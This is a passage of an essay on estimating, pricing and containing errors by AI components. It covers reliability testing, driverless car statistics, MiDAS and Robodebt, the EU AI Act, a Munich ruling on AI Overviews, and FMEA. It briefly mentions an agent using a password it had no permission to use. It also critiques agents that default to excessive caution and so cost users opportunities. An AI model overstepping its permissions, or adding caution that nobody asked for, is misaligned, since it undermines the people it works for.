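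Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Engineers sometimes use reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly that rate fell as they removed earlier faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs and assumed the trend would continue. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

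Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They argue that if the only evidence is that a system has run for some time without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Greater confidence requires strong prior evidence, such as experience with very similar systems. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not enough.

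Testing can still show some low error rates despite these results. Butler and Finelli's main example was a flight control system, which handles about ten inputs a second, so its permitted failure rate per input is tiny. For a system that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, the same calculation gives about 16 months of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

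Many AI components are closer to the slow system. An invoice reader can process 30,000 test invoices in hours, but somebody has to prepare the right answers, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per invoice. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their message was still valid, although cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other writers commonly attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can realistically collect.

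### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a well-known example of this problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far they would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

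*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND and others for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposed a method for samples of up to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. It also matters little for the 8.8-billion-mile figure, since Kalra and Paddock expected 96 deaths over that distance.

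Billions of miles of driving are needed mainly to estimate death rates precisely and to show small improvements. If the rate for human drivers is 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the US figure for 2024, then 525 million miles of driving would have about an 87% chance of showing that a car with an 80% lower rate is safer. Two or fewer deaths over that distance would be enough to show this.

Real fleets have now driven far enough to test part of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. By September 2026 the fleet had driven 271 million miles. Waymo estimates that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than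 human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives this reduction as 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026.

This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet with none would barely pass the rule-of-three test, and a single death would raise the distance needed to about 395 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it may not be the right comparison for robotaxis in cities.

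The public also had to bear the risk while this evidence accumulated. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that regulations would have to adapt as evidence came in.

### Wrong answer keys

A test can't measure an error rate much lower than the error rate of its answer key. If 0.5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect component will appear to make 150 errors in 30,000 test cases. The team has to investigate all 150 before it can claim that none were real. Checking only the disagreements between the component and the key will still miss any mistakes they share.

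Mistakes in answer keys can be much more common than this. In the agent reliability study discussed earlier, researchers dropped almost half of the customer service tasks because of errors.

Using a model to mark the answers introduces a similar problem. If the marker misses 30% of errors, then finding no errors in 30,000 tests rules out only error rates above about one in 7,000. Littlewood and Strigini raised this concern about simulated testing in general. Once it is easy to run more tests, the main doubts are about the software that runs them and the rule that decides whether each result is right.

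### When live cases differ from test cases

The rule of three assumes that test cases are a random sample of the cases the component will handle in use. Suppose a component reads 30,000 typed timesheets without an error. If 1% of real timesheets are handwritten, and the component misreads a tenth of those, its actual error rate is at least one in 1,000, ten times the upper limit the rule gives. A random sample of 30,000 real timesheets would have included about 300 handwritten ones and revealed about 30 errors.

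Reusing cases causes a less obvious version of the problem. A team might write 300 test questions and have a model reword each one 100 times. If the component always gets every version of a question right or every version wrong, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300, and a result with no errors rules out only error rates above 1%.

Conditions can also change after launch. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Waymo staff, describes a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco. In early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into busier areas, where the human crash rate was over 30% higher than average. A comparison with the county average would have overstated the cars'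 safety during early testing and understated it after the launch.

Failures also need the same definition in both sets of data. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported driverless car crashes were serious enough that a person would typically have reported them to the police.

Some live inputs are chosen to cause errors rather than drawn at random. A fraudster who finds one unusual invoice that makes a component wrongly approve a payment can send it again every day, even if the component errs on only one in a million ordinary invoices.

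### Estimating rare failures of language models

A team can learn more from each test by focusing on cases where it expects failures. Suppose 1% of customer messages are ambiguous, and a component mishandles 50 out of 10,000 ambiguous messages. These failures affect about one message in 20,000 overall, so the team would need about a million messages of ordinary traffic to see 50 of them. But this estimate doesn't cover failures among the other 99% of messages, which need their own tests.

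Unlike most software, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. A program can therefore calculate the probability of a particular output for a given input without waiting for that output to appear. For example, the probability of a short command is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

Suppose a model must never issue the command "delete all records". A team tests 10,000 typical requests and finds that the probability of this command is practically zero for 9,999 of them and 0.1% for the other. The average is one in 10 million. If the team had run each request once, it would almost certainly not have seen the command.

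The team can then try to predict the highest probability among a larger number of requests. If the highest probability among 100 requests is one in a million, and the highest among 10,000 is one in 10,000, the same trend would give one in 100 among a million requests. This prediction is a useful warning, but like one from a reliability growth model, it assumes the trend continues beyond the data.

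These calculations work best for a few exact outputs, but dangerous medical advice can take too many forms to list. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the probability of the final output also depends on the reasoning it produces, so the team has to sample that reasoning many times. A company that rents a model may not have access to the probabilities.

### Limiting what a failure can do

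When a team can't show that failures are rare enough, it can make them less harmful. The payroll company could let the component prepare payments but have ordinary code block any pay run whose total differs from the previous month's by more than 2%, or that sends money to an account added that week. The component could still misread a timesheet and underpay someone, but it could no longer bankrupt the company by itself.

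Engineers in other fields have long designed systems this way. Willison (2025) quotes an online commenter who says that most classical engineering deals with unreliable parts "all of the time", including the people on a production line, and that software engineers are unusual in having mostly avoided the problem.

### Adding independent checks

An independent safeguard can also make it possible to demonstrate that a system meets a strict requirement. Suppose an AI component controls an industrial oven and overheats it at most once in 10,000 hours, and a thermal cut-off fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, dangerous overheating happens at most once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this by running the whole system would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without an accident. Testing the parts separately would take 3,000 trials of the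 cut-off without a failure and 30,000 hours of running the component without overheating, which ten ovens could complete in about four months.

This depends mostly on the safeguard failing independently of the model, and a second AI model may not. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and two models each fail on a random half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each has an error rate of 1%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail in one case in 10,000. Instead, both fail in one case in 200, which is 50 times as often. A thermal cut-off is a better safeguard because it measures something different, and the cases that are hard for the model aren't hard for it.

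### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a failure can affect while the team collects evidence from real cases. Google, which calls this canarying, tests a new release on a small part of the normal workload. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, then San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

The rule of three can help set the size of each stage. To detect an error rate of one in 1,000 before expanding, the team should run about 3,000 cases, which gives a 95% chance of at least one error. The team also has to notice that error, so it may need to check every case in the first stage by hand, even if it later checks only a sample. If a failure could kill someone, even the first stage needs a safeguard, because the evidence comes from letting the failure happen.

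## Who decides what an error costs, and can every harm be priced?

The thresholds and limits in earlier sections depend on someone deciding how bad each kind of error is. A bank that sets the threshold for its own fraud detector pays for many of the errors itself. A benefits agency that wrongly accuses someone of fraud may lose very little, while the accused person can't pay the rent. The agency may therefore judge the error to be much less serious than the accused person does.

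### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers of science had a version of this argument in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

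Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that it is probable enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Setting a decision threshold follows the same logic, because the right threshold also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

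Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If a scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey's solution was for the scientist to give them both the probability and let each decide.

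Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and had to judge whether the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he called Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

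### Should the supplier choose the threshold?

For an AI component, Jeffrey's solution means that the supplier reports a calibrated probability for each case and the user chooses the threshold. This usually seems better, because the supplier doesn't know what an error costs each user. The clinicians who considered thresholds for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, thought anything from 5% to 40% was reasonable. If the supplier reported only "operate" or "don't operate" at a 10% threshold, a doctor who preferred 5% wouldn't learn that a patient's risk was 8%.

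However, users who can choose a threshold may not realise that they should. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, use a threshold of 50% by default, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, according to the manual page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the 50% threshold as a convention with no clear principle behind it.

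The supplier makes a similar choice while training the model. According to an ethics article from the Prindle Institute (2021), the philosopher Karaca argues that the person who builds the model chooses how much weight to give different errors, even if they all get the same weight. The user makes another such choice when deciding whether to accept the model.

An AI agent that books flights or moves money often has to act without asking its user about each risk, so its developer has to give it some attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) recommends that developers who don't know a user's attitude assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. Jeffrey had rejected a similar rule because the strictest standard is wrong for everyone who needs a looser one. The recommendation partly meets his objection, since the agent should follow the user's own attitude once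 it is known. Until then, users who would have accepted more risk miss opportunities because of the agent's caution.

### Judgements hidden inside the probability

Even a supplier who reports only probabilities has made choices that the user can't see. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made this objection to Jeffrey's position. Scientists risk errors when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, all before they report a probability. Users can't weigh these risks unless someone discloses them.

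Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed it to rats for two years and published the results in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on the study, and pathologists later examined the same slides of female rats' livers twice more. The table shows how many rats they judged to have tumours.

| Evaluation | Rats given no dioxin (86) | Rats given 10 nanograms per kg a day (50) |
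|---|---|---|
| 1978, original study | 9 | 20 |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 | 27 |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 | 9 |

The difference in tumour rates between the dosed and undosed rats was about 30 percentage points in the first evaluation, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. All three found that dioxin caused tumours, but their estimates of how many differed by a factor of two. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 evaluation.

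Many of the slides were borderline, and the seven pathologists in 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as harmless will underestimate the danger to the public, while counting them all as tumours may cause unnecessary costs for industry. Hiding which rats got dioxin couldn't fully solve this, because the higher doses caused other visible liver damage.

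Pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying rat liver growths in the mid-1980s, which could explain much of the fall, so the counts don't show that the paper industry influenced the result it paid for. But a regulator who received only a probability of cancer at each dose wouldn't have known how much that probability depended on borderline slides.

Labelling training data for an AI component involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose an agency trains a fraud detector on past cases and labels every mismatch between two income records as fraud, although half of the mismatches are honest mistakes. When the detector gives a case an 80% chance of being fraud, the real chance may be only 40%. The detector will look perfectly calibrated on the agency's test data, because the test cases have the same faulty labels. Users who choose their own thresholds therefore also need to know how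 the supplier labelled doubtful cases.

### When someone else pays for the errors

A threshold that minimises an organisation's own costs can be badly wrong once other people's costs are counted. Suppose that a missed fraud costs a benefits agency $2,000, and a false accusation costs it $50 in staff time. To minimise its own costs, the agency should accuse anyone whose chance of fraud is above 50 ÷ 2,050, or about 2.4%. If a false accusation also costs the accused person $8,000 in lost benefits, penalties and legal fees, the threshold should be 8,050 ÷ 10,050, or about 80%.

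These costs are invented, but a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 shows what can happen. The state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud and, in many cases, to decide on its own that someone was guilty. Besides repaying the benefits, people had to pay a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

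| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

When the software worked alone, 15% of its accusations were correct. At the invented costs above, 100 such accusations would gain the agency $25,750 and cost the 85 wrongly accused people $680,000. The agency would have no financial reason to stop, because its own accounts would not include those people's losses.

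Accuracy could also have made MiDAS look respectable. If the software had screened two million claims and missed no fraud, its 44,100 false accusations would have given it an error rate of 2.2%, or about 98% accuracy.

The state did pay some of these costs itself. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit, or about $450 per wrong finding, not counting refunds. The settlement came at least seven years after the accusations. A payment that comes so late has little influence on the people who set the threshold.

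Findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often, but this doesn't show that the staff caught the software's mistakes. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

### A faulty rule or a faulty model?

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm without making any errors in arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only annual income. The scheme divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight.

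Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The yearly total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count this as A$1,000 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would then be expected to disprove this, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

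In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The fault was in the rule, so testing the software's output against the rule would have shown 100% accuracy, just as Phoenix could correctly calculate pay from the wrong hours. An AI model that applied the same rule with 98% accuracy would have produced nearly all of the same false debts.

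A team can separate the two kinds of fault by asking whether the result would still be wrong if the component applied the rule perfectly to perfect data. If so, a more accurate model won't help, and somebody has to change the rule. If not, the fault lies in the model or its data. MiDAS needed a rule change too, because a mismatch between records doesn't show that someone intended to deceive.

### One average, different groups

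Errors can also fall mostly on one group of people without changing the average much. Suppose a component handles 10,000 applicants and is wrong for 1% of the 9,000 in the larger group and 11% of the 1,000 in the smaller one. It makes 90 errors in the larger group and 110 in the smaller one, so it is 98% accurate overall.

Real differences have been larger than this. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong 12.1% of the time overall, but 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the time for lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin tone alone would have hidden part of the difference. The programs are long out of date, but an average can hide such a gap in any model.

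Finding the gap takes more test cases than measuring the average. If a test of 1,000 random applicants includes 100 from the smaller group and 11 of those results are wrong, the group's true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. A group that makes up 1% of applicants would contribute only about ten cases. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that balancing a test set by sex, ethnicity, age and medical outcome at once requires either a very large dataset or some compromise. The compromise may leave out the combinations where the model does worst.

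A detector that treats two groups equally by one measure can also treat them unequally by another. Detector A's precision fell from 50% to about 9% when fraud became rarer. The same gap would appear between two groups of customers if fraud made up 2% of payments in one and 0.2% in the other, even though an honest payment would have the same chance of a false alarm in both. About 91% of flagged payments in the second group would be honest, so staff who treated all flags alike would be unfair to that group's customers.

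An imperfect detector can't have the same recall, false positive rate and precision in two groups with different base rates. Somebody has to decide which of these measures should be equal, and more data won't settle the question.

### Harms that people refuse to price

Some people object to putting a price on certain errors. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. With Benjamin Franklin's ratio of a hundred to one, the threshold is about 99%.

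But a probability above the threshold isn't always enough to punish someone. Imagine that 95 of the 100 people in a stadium climbed the fence without paying, and nobody knows which ones. Each person is 95% likely to be guilty, so fining everyone would be 95% accurate and meet the 91% threshold. Most people would still find the fines unjust, because there is no evidence about any particular person. The five who paid could complain that they had no chance to show their tickets, and the fines being worthwhile on average wouldn't answer that complaint.

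Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a related problem in medicine. A team building a detector for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can multiply the penalty for a missed cancer by a factor that reflects how serious the error is. Choosing any factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, and some philosophers deny that the two are comparable.

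People who refuse to choose a factor still make the trade-off. Suppose a hospital could lower its threshold and find one more melanoma for every 200 extra healthy patients it examines. If it keeps the threshold where it is, it has in effect decided that finding the melanoma isn't worth 200 examinations. Courts make a similar trade-off, because a court that never risked convicting an innocent person could never convict anyone. Any threshold between the extremes implies how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other, even if nobody has stated the number.

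Thresholds do imply prices, as this reply says, but that doesn't show that the prices are fair, or that an organisation may do anything whose benefits exceed them. The hospital's price follows from its limited number of appointments, and wouldn't entitle it to let a patient die in exchange for 201 free examinations.

People can have a right to know what an agency accuses them of, see the evidence and answer it before they lose any money, even though they can't have a right to a system that never makes mistakes. An agency can require these steps and then choose the threshold with the lowest cost given that requirement. Under such a rule, MiDAS could have flagged the same 40,195 cases, but it couldn't have decided them alone.

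Fixed steps cost money too. If an agency holds 10,000 hearings at $40 each and they prevent 500 wrongful penalties, it spends $800 per wrongful penalty prevented. Someone who believes in due process can accept that calculation without agreeing that the hearings should stop if they prevented only five. But the hearings still have to be funded, and if they are slow or hard to attend, they may not protect people in practice.

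### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". High-risk systems include many of those used in education, law enforcement and public services, and some products such as medical scanners, but not a shop's search box.

The Act doesn't say what level of accuracy is appropriate. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained that "accuracy" here means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, rather than accuracy in the statistical sense. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to list the measures it used, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups of people as well as overall. In most cases the provider may assess its own compliance.

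Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices this leaves to providers: which measures to use, how to combine them, what data to test on and what result is good enough. They argue that each is a value judgement as well as a technical decision. For example, a provider could require a melanoma detector to do as well as a doctor, but would have to decide whether that means an average dermatologist or the best one. A detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should be more accurate than they are. One that only adds a check to family doctor visits could be useful even if it were less accurate.

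Technical standards will probably not settle these questions. A European standard on accuracy was still a draft when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the paper's authors expected the standard to cover procedures, such as how to select a measure and what to document. They think no single required threshold could work for such different uses. That seems right, since the acceptable error rate for payroll would be far too strict for a shop's search box. But without a required threshold, the Act leaves the first decision to a company that profits from selling the system and may bear few of the consequences of its errors. Much depends on whether regulators have the skill to challenge that company's reasons.

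The timetable has also been changing. The original Act applied these requirements to the uses it lists from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say authorities could start imposing fines of up to €15 million in August 2027, so providers should check the amended text for the dates that apply to them.

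### Making the maker pay

Courts can also change who bears the cost of an error. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews. Google's search box had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the publisher's online shop. The Overview for that search began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had mixed them up with other companies.

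According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages made that connection, and the main source didn't mention the publishers. The court therefore treated the Overview as Google's own statement. German law generally holds search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation, because the internet would be hard to use without search engines. The court saw no need to give AI Overviews the same protection, since people can still find information through ordinary links.

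Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The publishers had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers used its online form. A similar Overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. It didn't have to decide this, because Google had received one and still hadn't compared the Overview with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter most to search companies.

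The order is an interim injunction, so Google doesn't have to pay damages, and the publishers didn't have to prove Google was at fault. Repeating the claims cost Google almost nothing before the order, but each repetition could now bring a fine of up to €250,000. If showing an Overview earned Google one cent (an invented figure) and every repetition brought the maximum fine, the break-even error rate for these claims would be about one in 25 million.

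Google said it would appeal. In a statement reported by the trade magazine Security Management, it said it works to ensure the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the publishers' complaint. The court didn't ask how often Overviews are right, because a company that one Overview falsely links to fraud isn't helped by the accuracy of the others.

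Other German courts may not follow Munich. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend toward similar liability, citing decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that accept it under different laws. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. The legal claims differed from those in Munich, but the court also took a different view of whose statements AI summaries are. According to Grünecker, it found that users understand the summaries to come from other websites, and it declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements.

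Liability also covers only some errors. A publisher can notice a false accusation, hire a lawyer and sue. Nobody will sue over the wrong opening year for a museum, and a person who follows bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad. Grünecker warns that holding search companies responsible for every summary could make them too restrictive. They might stop showing correct warnings about scam companies, and the people who then lost money would have no false statement to complain about.

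## How should a team ask what happens when the system is wrong?

A team can find out what a component's errors would do even if nobody has agreed who should pay for them. Eight questions cover most of it, and they work best in this order:

1. What counts as wrong? The team should decide this for each output before it tests anything. An agent that finishes a task by using a password it had no permission to use has failed, even if the result is right.
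2. How many errors will there be per week? Multiply the error rate by the weekly volume, separately for each kind of error.
3. Whom does each error harm, and by how much? People outside the organisation count too, and the worst plausible case matters as well as the typical one.
4. Who notices, and how soon? If the honest answer is "nobody", complaints will never reveal the real error rate.
5. Can anyone undo it? A clerk can correct a payslip before payday in seconds, but recovering an overpayment can take years.
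6. Would many cases fail together? An error that is harmless once may not be harmless 300 times in one morning.
7. What happens without the component? People make errors too, and leaving a job undone can also do harm.
8. What would make the team stop using it? The answer needs a number, a person who will act on it and something to fall back on.

The answers to the first three questions can end the discussion early, for example if the component would make three trivial mistakes a week. The team needs to answer the last one before launch, while it can still stop easily. Canada's government launched the Phoenix pay system without an adequate contingency plan.

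### The engineers' worksheet

Engineers have a standard worksheet for much of this, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). People from different jobs map a process step by step, list the ways each step could fail, and note the causes and effects. Car makers have used FMEA since the late 1960s, according to SAE International, an engineering standards body.

The team then rates each failure for severity, frequency and detectability, usually from 1 to 10 (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). A 10 for detectability means that nobody would catch the failure in time. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000 and starts with the failure that scores highest.

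Suppose a component reads invoices and gets descriptions and bank account numbers wrong equally often. Nobody checks the descriptions, but the bank rejects most payments to a misread account number. A team might rate the two failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | 2 | 8 | 9 | 144 |
| Wrong bank account number | 9 | 8 | 2 | 144 |

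*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the worksheet to AI. Each row lists a failure, its typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. For an overconfident model, the signal is errors made at high confidence, and one control is to let the model abstain. Other rows cover failures that wouldn't appear in a worksheet for brakes or pumps, such as an agent acting on an outdated memory, or losing a critical fact when it summarises a document for another agent.

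A worksheet with one row per failure works least well for the sixth question, whether many cases would fail together. Pan and colleagues report that such joint failures are a particular risk when several agents are built on the same model.

### Why multiplying the ratings goes wrong

Both failures in the table score 144, although one puts an expense in the wrong category and the other can send thousands of dollars to a stranger. In a manufacturing example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that could kill a customer (rated 10, 8 and 3) and a minor annoyance (rated 3, 8 and 10) both score 240.

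The ratings are only ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues show how erratic the product can be. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity (the first rating) by one point lifts the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. The scale also has large gaps, because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible.

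According to Quality Digest, the older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score. The car industry has since replaced the multiplied score with an "action priority", introduced in a joint German and American handbook, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary by the German industry's quality centre. The team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to frequency and then to detectability. If the result is "high", the team must either recommend better controls or write down why the existing ones are acceptable, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software company's help page. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own standard.

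In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Donald Wheeler (2011) proposes a simpler method: write the three ratings side by side, with severity first, and sort by the result. One reader objected that this ranks 811, a severe failure that hardly ever happens and is easy to catch, above 799, a failure that is almost as severe, happens constantly and escapes notice. The objection seems right to me, and a lookup table can handle such cases better than a strict sorting rule.

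Another reader, William Levinson, suggested multiplying real quantities instead of ratings: the probability of the failure, the probability that nobody catches it, and its cost in dollars. The product is the failure's expected cost. Levinson admitted that exact figures are much harder to get in practice than in theory. But a component that handles thousands of cases a month at least produces error counts, which the designer of a new car part may not have. Ratings are still useful for harms that the team can't price, or for failures that haven't happened yet.

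### Does the worksheet improve decisions?

There is little evidence that listing possible failures identifies the ones that actually occur, and most of what exists comes from hospitals. Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English hospitals list what could go wrong when staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, and rate how often each failure would happen. The researchers then compared the results with three years of the hospitals' own incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that the teams hadn't listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams' frequency ratings also had little relation to how often staff had reported each failure.

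Incident reports are an imperfect measure, because staff don't report every error and 22 incidents is a small number. But a team that forgets missed doses has a serious problem spotting omissions, much like the AI reviewers in Litvak's test. A team should therefore read its complaints and error logs before brainstorming, and ask at each step what the component might leave out.

Later studies mostly count the failures and fixes that teams list on the worksheet. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) tried the method on eight processes in a Finnish children's department. Small teams spent two to four hours on each process, and together they found 59 possible failures and planned 52 corrective actions. Staff had proposed 19 processes, but seven of the other 11 were dropped for lack of time. The study shows that the method is feasible for teams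 with a few hours to spend on each process, but not that it made patients safer. The paper notes that such studies seldom report a reduction in failures. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen, 2025), a review of 18 earlier studies, found that researchers hadn't systematically reported improvements either.

The evidence for AI is even thinner. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with machine learning practitioners who had just learned about FMEA and a related method, so it records their first impressions. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies both methods to the development of one image generator as a proof of concept.

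The ratings deserve much less trust than the list, but I think listing the possible failures is still worth a few hours because one overlooked failure can do a lot of damage. Wheeler calls all risk priority numbers nonsense and never uses FMEA, but concedes that going through one "beats the alternative of doing nothing" before production, when there are no data.

### What Google and NIST add

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of the company's People + AI Guidebook for product teams, starts with the user and is most helpful on what counts as an error. If an app finds a friend's flight confirmation in your email and adds the flight to your calendar, the software has worked as designed, but you will probably call it a mistake. The chapter also describes "background errors", which neither the user nor the system notices, such as a false search result that someone believes.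 User feedback won't reveal these, so the team has to look for them separately.

Google PAIR also lists circumstances that make errors riskier, including users who are new to the task, users who are busy with something else, and tasks with few acceptable outcomes. Its list of circumstances that lower the risk includes "extremely high system confidence", which is reasonable only for a calibrated model.

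The chapter's other main topic is what the user does next. Often the easiest answer is to give control back to the user, who then needs to know what has happened and what to do. Handing over control can itself be dangerous, for instance if a navigation app goes silent in rush-hour traffic in an unfamiliar city. A team using the companion worksheet, Google PAIR's *Errors + graceful failure*, spends about an hour collecting examples of errors and noting the stakes, the source and the user's way forward for each.

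NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US standards institute's voluntary risk management framework, recommends that organisations document the costs of errors, including non-financial ones, and the likelihood and size of each impact. It also recommends testing the system in conditions similar to real use and showing that it can fail safely when it meets cases beyond its knowledge. Organisations should also consider alternatives that don't use AI, which a team that has already bought a component may forget to do.

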